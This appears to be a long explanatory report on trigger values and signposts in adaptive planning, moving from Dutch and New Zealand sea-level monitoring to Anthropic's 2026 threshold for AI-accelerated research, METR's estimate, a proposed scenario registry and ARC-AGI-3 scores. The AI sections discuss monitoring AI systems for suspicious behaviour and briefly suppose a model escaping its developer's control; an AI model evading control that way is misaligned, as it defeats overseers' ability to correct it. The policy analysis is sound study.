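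The evaluation recommended keeping the group and giving it more support. Petersen became the group's chair in 2024, so these recommendations may deserve less weight than the unflattering findings. Still, none of the interviewees, even those who doubted the group, disputed that somebody should watch for signals. The evaluators partly accepted the stakeholders' objection. They suggested that the group could skip its annual advice in some years and concentrate on the six-yearly reviews, as long as it stayed ready to report urgent news in between.

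## The Afsluitdijk and New Zealand tide gauges: setting trigger values

The Dutch programme set no trigger values. A planner who wants a firmer rule has to choose one, and because measurements fluctuate, any value can lead to two kinds of error. The trigger may fire when nothing has changed (regretful action) or fail to fire when the policy has reached its tipping point (missed adaptation). In *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) showed how to calculate the chance of each error and tried the method on the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the Wadden Sea.

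### Two formulas

The calculation compares two possible worlds. In one, conditions are the same as today. In the other, they have reached the tipping point. For each world, analysts work out what readings the signpost could give and how many of them would be at or above the trigger. If S is the signpost's reading and T is the trigger value, the formulas are:

- Chance of a false alarm = P(S ≥ T, given current conditions)
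- Chance of correct detection = P(S ≥ T, given conditions at the tipping point)

The chance of missed adaptation is 1 minus the second figure. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed adaptation a Type II error. One sentence in the paper reverses the two terms, but the paper's formulas and graphs follow the usual convention.

Analysts can estimate the first probability from existing records, but they need a model for the second because nobody has yet measured the sea at the tipping point.

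Climate researchers looking for a trend usually report only the first probability, because convention puts the burden of proof on whoever claims something has changed. Raso and colleagues argue that this convention doesn't suit a government deciding about a dike, since failing to act can be as harmful as acting needlessly.

### A worked example

Suppose a dike will reach its tipping point if the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year. The sea now rises by 3 millimetres a year, close to the real Dutch figure, and the planners set the trigger halfway between the two rates, at 6.5. Their estimates of the rate are normally distributed around the true rate with a standard error of 2.5, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 2.5 of it.

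The trigger lies between the two possible rates, 3 and 10, and is 1.4 standard errors from each. About 8 percent of estimates will set off a false alarm if the true rate is still 3, and the same share will miss the change if it is 10. With a standard error of 5, the trigger is 0.7 standard errors from each rate, and both error rates rise to about 24 percent.

Moving the trigger makes one error rarer and the other more common, so the best value depends on what each error costs. Adding the two expected costs together and finding the lowest total gives this formula for the example:

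Best trigger = 6.5 + (standard error² ÷ 7) × ln(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The 7 is the gap between the two rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the errors cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the best trigger is the halfway point. Suppose a needless dike costs €100 million and a missed change costs €400 million.

| Standard error | Trigger (mm a year) | False alarms | Misses | Combined cost |
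|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.5 (halfway) | 8% | 8% | €40 million |
| 2.5 | 5.3 (best) | 18% | 3% | €30 million |
| 5 | 6.5 (halfway) | 24% | 24% | €121 million |
| 5 | 1.5 (best) | 62% | 4% | €80 million |
| any | none: build now | 100% | 0% | €100 million |

With the more precise signpost, the planners should accept more false alarms to avoid expensive misses. With the less precise one, the best trigger is below the current rate of rise, so it would probably fire at the first reading. The halfway trigger would be worse than building the dike immediately.

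Raso and colleagues also add the two costs, which gives the two worlds equal weight although one may be far more likely. A planner who thought a rate of 10 millimetres very unlikely would choose a higher trigger, but under deep uncertainty experts can't agree on how likely it is. The people who pay for a needless dike may also differ from those a missed change would flood. Raso and colleagues therefore regard choosing a signpost as mostly technical and choosing its trigger value as partly political.

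The formulas also leave out lead time. They measure whether the signpost detects the tipping point once conditions have reached it, but the new dike should be finished by then. If the planners have to start building when the rate reaches 8 millimetres a year, they have to distinguish 3 from 8 rather than 3 from 10. With a standard error of 2.5 and a trigger set halfway between them, at 5.5, the chance of each kind of error doubles to about 16 percent.

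### Testing signposts for the Afsluitdijk

Dutch safety standards require the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam, to protect against conditions expected once in 10,000 years. A national assessment found that it fell short. According to *Van contract tot realisatie*, a notice from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, work to strengthen the dam and raise it by 2 metres began in 2019.

Raso and colleagues modelled a decision due around 2050 on whether to alter a renovated dam. If the yearly chance of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000, the government would raise the dam again. If it had fallen to 1 in 12,000, the government could remove part of the outer dike and create more natural habitat. Otherwise it would leave the dam alone.

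To find these tipping points, the researchers simulated storms and counted the dam as failing when too much water came over the top. They repeated the simulation for different rates of sea-level rise and strengths of storm surge, the extra height that wind and low air pressure add to the sea. They calculated how well three signposts would detect each tipping point. The first two use the tide gauge at Den Oever, near the dam.

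| Signpost | Higher risk from faster sea-level rise | Higher risk from stronger surges | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of sea-level rise, averaged over 10 years | recognises it with little error | almost never recognises it | not reported |
| Highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years | recognises it | recognises it, with more errors | no trigger keeps both errors low |
| The same, averaged over five stations | not reported | not reported | much better, but some risk of error remains |

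The first signpost would not detect stronger surges, which would make the dam less safe but leave the average sea level almost the same. It would be a good choice if the speed of sea-level rise were the only thing that could change. The yearly maximum includes both the sea level and the surge, so it responds to a change in either.

The second signpost did not detect the lower risk because the change was too small for one gauge to reveal, given how much storms vary from year to year. A fall in the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000 reduces it by only a sixth, while a rise to 1 in 5,000 doubles it.

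Adding stations reduces this noise. Given the surge variability in the model, a 20-year average from one station has a standard error of about 11 centimetres. Five independent stations would reduce it to about 5 centimetres. But one storm can raise the water at all five, so they are not independent, and Raso and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this overstates the benefit.

The University of Central Florida describes a study of 79 European tide gauges that used similarities between extreme events at different stations to separate large-scale changes in surges from local noise. The changes differed by region. In some areas, a surge that had a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year in the 1960s now has a chance closer to 1 percent.

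For the higher-risk case, Raso and colleagues also estimated the cost of a needless reinforcement at €380 million and of a missed one at €320 million. The second figure is the extra flood damage expected if the chance of failure doubled, since expected damage is €320 million now. Triggers between 2.3 and 2.6 metres gave the lowest combined cost, depending on whether the sea or the surges had changed. On these figures, even a well-timed reinforcement costs more than the extra flood damage expected without it, so the case for reinforcing the dam would depend on the safety standard or on benefits that the estimate omits.

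### Less noise or an earlier answer

Planners can also reduce noise by averaging over a longer period, but the signpost then responds more slowly. Dutch sea-level records show how long a small change can go undetected. Deltares' *Zeespiegelmonitor* (2022) reports that the sea rose by 1.8 millimetres a year until about 1990 and by 2.9 ± 0.4 millimetres a year over the last 30 years. The two previous editions had found a constant trend.

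With the same year-to-year scatter, a ten-year trend is about five times as uncertain as a 30-year one. Here the uncertainty would be about 2 millimetres a year either way. A ten-year signpost could therefore reveal a jump from 3 to 10 millimetres a year, but would often miss the change of about 1 millimetre a year that actually occurred. A 30-year trend is precise enough to show that change, but half of its data are more than 15 years old.

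Better analysis can reduce noise without a longer wait. Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging attributes the discovery to correcting the measurements for the combined effect of wind and tide.

The flood that planners fear most is usually a poor signpost because it happens so rarely. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) divides a signpost's usefulness into relevance (how closely it tracks what matters) and observability (how well people can measure it). A once-in-a-century flood is as relevant as possible to a dike built to withstand it, but few people would see enough such floods to notice a change.

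The researchers illustrated the choice with records from the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined that in 1985 the city had adopted a plan to raise its levees if floods above 2,000 cubic metres a second became more frequent than once in 25 years. One signpost was the 15-year average of yearly peak flows, and the other was the highest flow in the past 25 years.

The average began rising in 1997, while the maximum stayed below all its possible trigger values until 2010. In 2012 the average passed the highest of its possible trigger values, and the maximum gave a high-confidence signal. Raso and colleagues therefore suggest using the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation. The average gave the city more time to prepare, but it can miss a change in which only the most extreme floods become larger. The test covered one river and used existing data.

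Simulations for the Battery, a tide gauge in New York, were more discouraging. The researchers made the once-in-a-century surge grow by 1 metre over 100 years. Even with the best method for each case, it took 90 to 120 years to detect the increase with 95 percent confidence in half of the simulated records. When they assumed that the pattern of surges was not changing, they detected one kind of increase in only about a quarter of records after a century.

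### Small floods as a warning of large ones

Those simulations left out sea-level rise, which makes floods of every size more frequent. Researchers in New Zealand used this increase in frequency to design triggers for six tide gauges around the country. The triggers use counts of moderately high storm tides, which are common enough to observe, to foresee the more damaging ones.

They define an adaptation threshold, their term for a tipping point, as five storm tides in ten years that reach a height now expected about once a century. The trigger and early signal are also five storm tides in ten years, but at lower heights. The dates are medians across the six sites and three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios.

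| Stage | Yearly chance of reaching the height at today's sea level | Count needed in ten years | Median start of the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 18%, about once in 5 years | 5 | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5%, about once in 20 years | 5 | 2043 |
| Adaptation threshold | 1%, about once in 100 years | 5 | 2054 |

By Raso's two formulas, if storms arrive independently and the sea stays at its present level, the early signal has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in any given decade, and the trigger about a 0.02 percent chance. False alarms from the trigger should therefore be very rare. But once the sea has risen enough for the average count to be five per decade, about 44 percent of decades will still have fewer than five by chance, so the trigger is more likely to be late than to give a false alarm.

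The New Zealand researchers were 80 percent confident that the early signal would come before the threshold, but only 50 percent confident that the trigger would. These figures come from comparing the ranges of possible dates for each stage, which overlap. In any single record, the trigger cannot come after the threshold, because every tide that reaches the higher mark also passes the lower one. But the trigger may leave too little time before the threshold is reached.

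The median dates leave little time to act. They mark the start of each ten-year count, so the fifth event for the trigger might not arrive until 2052, two years before the threshold's decade begins. By comparison, the Environment Agency now allows 30 years for a new Thames barrier. The early signal would be complete by 2039 at the latest, leaving about 15 years. A council that needs more than 15 years to move a settlement inland would have to start before either count was complete.

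Lower heights would give more warning, but the researchers found it hard to choose a trigger that would reliably precede the threshold without coming decades too early. They also recommend monitoring social and economic changes, such as insurers withdrawing cover or residents losing access to places where they gather food. These signposts may also better meet the Dutch criteria that Haasnoot and colleagues applied, especially the criterion that a signpost should convince the people who must act.

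### Why the triggers failed on other coasts

The researchers then tried the New Zealand rule at five foreign gauges. It worked much the same at Newlyn in Britain, but not at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, Zanzibar in Tanzania, Cuxhaven in Germany or Galveston in Texas.

The reason is the difference in height between common and rare storm tides. At Cabo San Lucas and Zanzibar, most of the variation comes from the tide, which reaches similar heights every year, so a once-in-a-century level is only slightly higher than a common one. At Cuxhaven and Galveston, rare storms push the water far higher than ordinary storms.

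Suppose the once-in-5-years water level is 10 centimetres below the once-in-a-century level on one coast and 1 metre below it on another. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, today's once-in-a-century level will become the once-in-5-years level after 20 years on the first coast and after 200 years on the second. The same trigger therefore may not give useful warning on both coasts.

At Cabo San Lucas and Zanzibar, the signal, trigger and threshold came too close together in time to use in sequence, and the early signals were already appearing. Cuxhaven and Galveston were unlikely to reach the threshold before 2200. A coast could suffer a disastrous surge long before it had five in ten years.

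To make the method work on these coasts, the researchers changed the threshold as well as the triggers. For Zanzibar, they required 50 events instead of five in ten years at the once-in-a-century height. For Cuxhaven and Galveston, they required only three, at a height now expected once in 20 years. The new definitions separated the dates more clearly, but they also changed what counted as failure. Residents of Zanzibar might find their town unliveable well before the fiftieth flood. The researchers treat their thresholds as demonstrations and want communities to choose the real ones. However, a community may choose a threshold for which no trigger gives timely warning.

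The method also assumes that storms will stay as they are while the sea rises. Joao Morim, a coastal scientist, disputes this in the US Geological Survey's *Storm surges are more extreme than previously thought, new study finds*. Morim's team found that in some parts of the United States, increasing storm intensity can matter as much as sea-level rise. If storms strengthen, the thresholds will come sooner than the New Zealand method predicts.

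### When no trigger is good enough

When every trigger value leaves a high chance of a false alarm, a miss or both, Raso and colleagues advise planners to look for a better signpost, as they did for the Afsluitdijk by adding stations. If there is none, or if it would cost more than it is worth, planners should redesign the plan to include a static robust action, which does not wait for a signal. An adaptive plan that relies on an unreliable signpost may be worse than a fixed plan, because its owners believe they can adjust in time.

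They measure the value of waiting as the difference between the cost of acting needlessly now and the lowest combined cost of any trigger. In the worked example, building immediately costs €100 million. Waiting for the best trigger saves €70 million with the more precise signpost, but only €20 million with the less precise one. The cost of monitoring for decades, or of building in a hurry later, could easily use up that €20 million.

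Whether a noisy signpost justifies acting now also depends on the costs. If a miss cost €100 million instead of €400 million, the halfway trigger would have a combined cost of about €48 million even with the less precise signpost, and waiting would still be much cheaper than building. The case for early action is strongest when the signpost is poor and a miss costs far more than a needless action.

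This adds to RAND's warning-time logic tree the condition that the warning must be reliable as well as early. A signal that usually appears 20 years ahead gives a city enough time to build a barrier that takes ten years, but it is little help if the city misses one such signal in four.

Planners could pay now for the slowest part of the largest project, such as the design or the land, and wait for better evidence before building it. This shortens the remaining lead time, so they can use a later trigger, when the change is larger and easier to distinguish from noise.

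All these calculations cover only changes included in a model. Raso and colleagues accept that a surprise outside the model could cause even a well-designed signpost to fail. Their Afsluitdijk model allows surges to become stronger on average but not more variable. For the largest surprises, such as an unstable ice sheet, there may be no usable signpost. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) recommends research into whether such instabilities would give any meaningful early warning.

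## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Some AI developers have written triggers into their plans too. In a frontier safety policy, a developer of the most capable AI models names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it considers necessary once a model has them. Each such ability is a capability threshold, and the developer tests whether its models have reached one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI's policy has two risk levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes all three as adaptive triggers because stricter safety requirements apply once a model reaches a given level.

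One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met this threshold, days after an outside evaluator published its own estimate of how fast the company was progressing.

### The text of the threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. Anthropic concentrates on research into AI itself, because faster progress there could bring all the other dangers sooner. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

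- Full replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- Dramatic acceleration: the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the increase, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

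To count as dramatic acceleration, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain in total. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

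Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.

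Measures of productivity are therefore misleading signposts for this threshold. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, researchers' output could double while the rate of progress rose by much less.

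Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, whether by employees or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
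- report on all this publicly, with at least one external reviewer

The policy gives no date for any of these items. Anthropic puts its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue strongly that thieves backed by powerful states, malicious employees and the AI models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the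 careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

### How Anthropic came to declare it met

The declaration appeared in a Form S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions Anthropic filed within about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two |
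| 26 October, first filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | It has already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November, document on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 model | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November, second amendment | It has met the threshold |

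Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. That is compatible with its assessment of Mythos 5.2 the day before, because dramatic acceleration is a property of a series of models and the research behind them. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

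### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI models. From August to October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing, computing power, employee surveys and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

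The team based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The team compared the score's growth before and since October 2025. The first four rows of the table come from that assessment, and METR calculated the last row from Anthropic's private August report.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
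| METR's overall judgment, for tasks with clear specifications | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One of Anthropic's own leading indicators | 1.97 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The narrow interval around 1.9 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not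 these doubts about which models and dates to compare.

METR was more confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. These judgments are relevant to the policy's second condition, which requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution.

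Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions but not what they covered. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason if faster AI progress is itself the danger, but it leaves the public dependent on a few people's judgment. Even the published estimate relies on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

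On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic had said that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The review agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, reads the November findings as showing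 that the company had crossed it.

An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so reporting them as different answers hides how close the decision is. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. For this purpose, METR's multiple could be too low if AI was already helping in 2025, or too high if progress was faster in an earlier period without such help.

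### The same threshold in planning terms

The town with the sea wall could count back from its tipping point to work out when to start work on a barrier. Anthropic's policy includes some of the quantities needed for a similar calculation.

| Planning term | What the policy provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep catastrophic risks low, with a strong argument that neither people nor AI systems will cause a catastrophe | A commitment by Anthropic to meet it unilaterally |
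| Adaptation tipping point | None stated | The pace of progress at which existing safeguards stop being good enough |
| Signpost | Rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | A named index and a method of calculating the baseline |
| Early signal | None for automated research | A lower value that would start preparation |
| Trigger | Double the baseline rate, observed or expected | A rule for settling doubtful cases |
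| Next action | Five kinds of security, testing and reporting work | Dates, and a test of when each is complete |
| Lead time | None stated | How long each action will take |

Anthropic acknowledges some of these gaps, writing that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. Such thresholds would supply the missing early signal.

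Without a tipping point, it is hard to judge whether the trigger comes early enough. METR calls the threshold an early warning, and its view that the July models were low-risk suggests that Anthropic could cross the threshold some time before its safeguards failed. The industry recommendations, however, describe the protection a developer should have at the threshold, including security against attackers backed by powerful states. By that standard, the trigger and the tipping point are the same, so a company that started work on this protection only at the trigger would be late by the full lead time.

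Recognising that the trigger has fired also takes time. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considers plausible but unproven, it took almost four months to declare it. With research moving at twice its earlier pace, that delay is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the earlier pace. A four-month delay hardly matters for a Thames barrier that takes 30 years to complete.

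### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic may treat the threshold as met when it expects a doubling, without waiting to observe one. It warns in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the company has already done the research that produced the model.

Suppose that AI doubles the pace of progress in January, but analysts can't confirm this until July because they need several new models to tell a lasting change from a single jump. If better security takes a year to build, a company that waits for confirmation will finish the following July. A company that forecasts the doubling six months ahead can start the previous July and finish just as analysts confirm the change. The time gained is always the forecast's lead time plus the delay in confirmation, which here are six months each.

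The Environment Agency did something similar when it brought forward the date for raising London's walls even though the Barrier was not yet closing more often. Anyone can compare the projections behind that decision with readings from the tide gauge at Southend. Anthropic's forecasts are not public, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. Without a published date or number, nobody outside the company can tell later whether the forecast was right. RAND's two tests for a signpost, that it should be unambiguous and genuine, are hard to apply to a forecast that only Anthropic and a few evaluators have seen.

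Anthropic could recover part of that loss without helping competitors. METR has seen forecasts of a future model's results, so it could compare them with the actual results and publish only how accurate the forecasts were. That would show how far to trust the next determination, although it would not have helped anyone check the one in November.

A false alarm would waste only part of the money spent, because most of the measures Anthropic plans would improve security or oversight even if progress did not double. A missed change could leave a company using powerful AI systems to do research without adequate oversight. By the reasoning that Raso and colleagues applied to dikes, this difference favours setting a low trigger and acting on weak evidence. If the trigger required Anthropic to stop training new models, a false alarm would cost far more, and the company would have good reason to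 wait for stronger evidence.

Evidence from inside a company may be weak even when it is not a forecast. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's employee survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and METR thought it revealed little about the level of risk. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is how Anthropic later met the threshold.

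### A trigger with its safeguards ready

Anthropic had already acted once without a firm conclusion. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

This was the natural choice under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period, which allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, and otherwise required stricter safeguards. Doubt about that distance therefore led to stricter safeguards, whereas a company whose research is accelerating can spend months debating whether an estimate of 1.97 meets a threshold of 2.

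The safeguards also had a short remaining lead time, because Anthropic could turn them on at release. They include filters that block dangerous requests, controlled access for trusted users, and security against theft. By contrast, several of the measures for AI-accelerated research are projects that Anthropic has not finished or cannot guarantee will succeed. In the ASL-3 case, Anthropic was more like the town that buys land and designs its barrier before the sea reaches the trigger.

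OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds resemble this earlier arrangement. Mengesha writes that the companies test for early warnings, name the people who decide, and commit to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. However, Mengesha's description of Anthropic is based on its original 2023 policy and is out of date, because Anthropic now distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

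### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic has revised both its thresholds and what they require. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In planning terms, the lower level could serve as an early signal for the higher. The July 2026 entry for automated research has no such lower level.

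In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its security standard did not have to protect against. This did not change the capability threshold, but it made the required safeguards easier to achieve. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed the commitment to act regardless of competitors, and the company issued four more versions by July.

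Frequent revision can be reasonable. Anthropic knows more about its models than it did in 2023, and the Thames plan also improved when the Agency learned how long construction takes. But the Agency changed the dates and kept the wall heights fixed. When a company can change the threshold, the safeguards and its own obligations while its models improve, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or relaxed its standards. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic made these changes to avoid a trigger, and it eventually declared this one met.

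### Mengesha's registry of responses

A company can revise its plan alone partly because nobody else's plan depends on it. Mengesha argues this is a weakness. Frontier safety policies have triggers for a company's own models, but they lack external signposts, adaptation pathways agreed in advance, and triggers that cover several kinds of harm together. Signposts of harm to society matter because a company can follow its rules exactly while the combined effects of many companies' models cause damage.

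In one of Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack disables the safety procedures of a biological laboratory. In another, a model escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so it is unclear how dangerous it is. Existing policies sort risks by type and have no explicit response to either. Cloud providers, governments and rival developers might not discuss what to do until the crisis has begun.

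Uncertainty about a threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers may also do too little if they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and do not know how others would respond.

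Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan for every relevant scenario, stating the threshold at which it would act, the action it would take and the resources set aside for it. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and participants would test them in exercises. Participants with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and participants might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their threshold was reached.

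Mengesha raises several objections to the idea:

- Companies benefit from keeping their options open, and precise triggers would limit their freedom to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors. Each would also bear the cost of preparations that mostly protect others.
- Badly set triggers would either produce false alarms that destroy trust or let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, monitoring would shrink to occasional check-ins.
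- Rival states and companies will not share sensitive information, and a registry with few members might achieve little.
- Nobody could guarantee compliance without enforcement. Participants might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out, and then feel safer than they were.
- Companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves.

Mengesha replies that cooperation can start with one country or a few willing companies, with restricted access to sensitive filings, and expand as trust grows. Mengesha argues that starting with an imperfect registry would be better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions need time to learn. The minimum would be scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This is a reasonable case for a trial, but Mengesha does not report one.

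Anthropic's threshold suggests how a registry could help and what would limit it. A standard form would have included the resources behind the company's five planned measures, and reviewers could have asked for dates. Other organisations could have filed their own responses to a declaration that AI was doubling the pace of research, such as closer inspection by a regulator or tighter security at a cloud provider. But a bond works only if somebody can decide whether its trigger has been met. With an estimate of 1.97, a threshold of 2 and most of the evidence redacted, the authority would need access at least as good as METR's, and METR's staff disagreed even with that access.

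## ARC-AGI-3 and other capability measures as signposts

The argument over Anthropic's threshold was hard to settle partly because most of the evidence was secret. Public tests of AI capability avoid that problem. A planner could use one as a signpost if it gave enough warning and its scores still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. The scores can't do this while every model fails almost all of the test, or once the best models pass almost all of it.

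### From under 1 percent to 100

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. Ordinary people can solve all of the games.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. Each level earns between 0 and 115 percent, and the total, averaged over all games, is at most 100 percent. For the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

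The leading models scored under 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and still did in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why they failed. Six months later, one model had a perfect score in one of ARC Prize's two setups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not reported |
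| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz reports the two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and the 79 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent without naming the setup, but that figure is too high to come from the standard setup.

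The foundation had expected that even a model able to solve a game would need more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports instead that a model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. If a model earns little on a level until it understands the game and nearly full marks afterwards, one new model can raise the total score a lot, so the test records breakthroughs well but gives little warning before they happen.

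### Which setup should a trigger use?

The two setups differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

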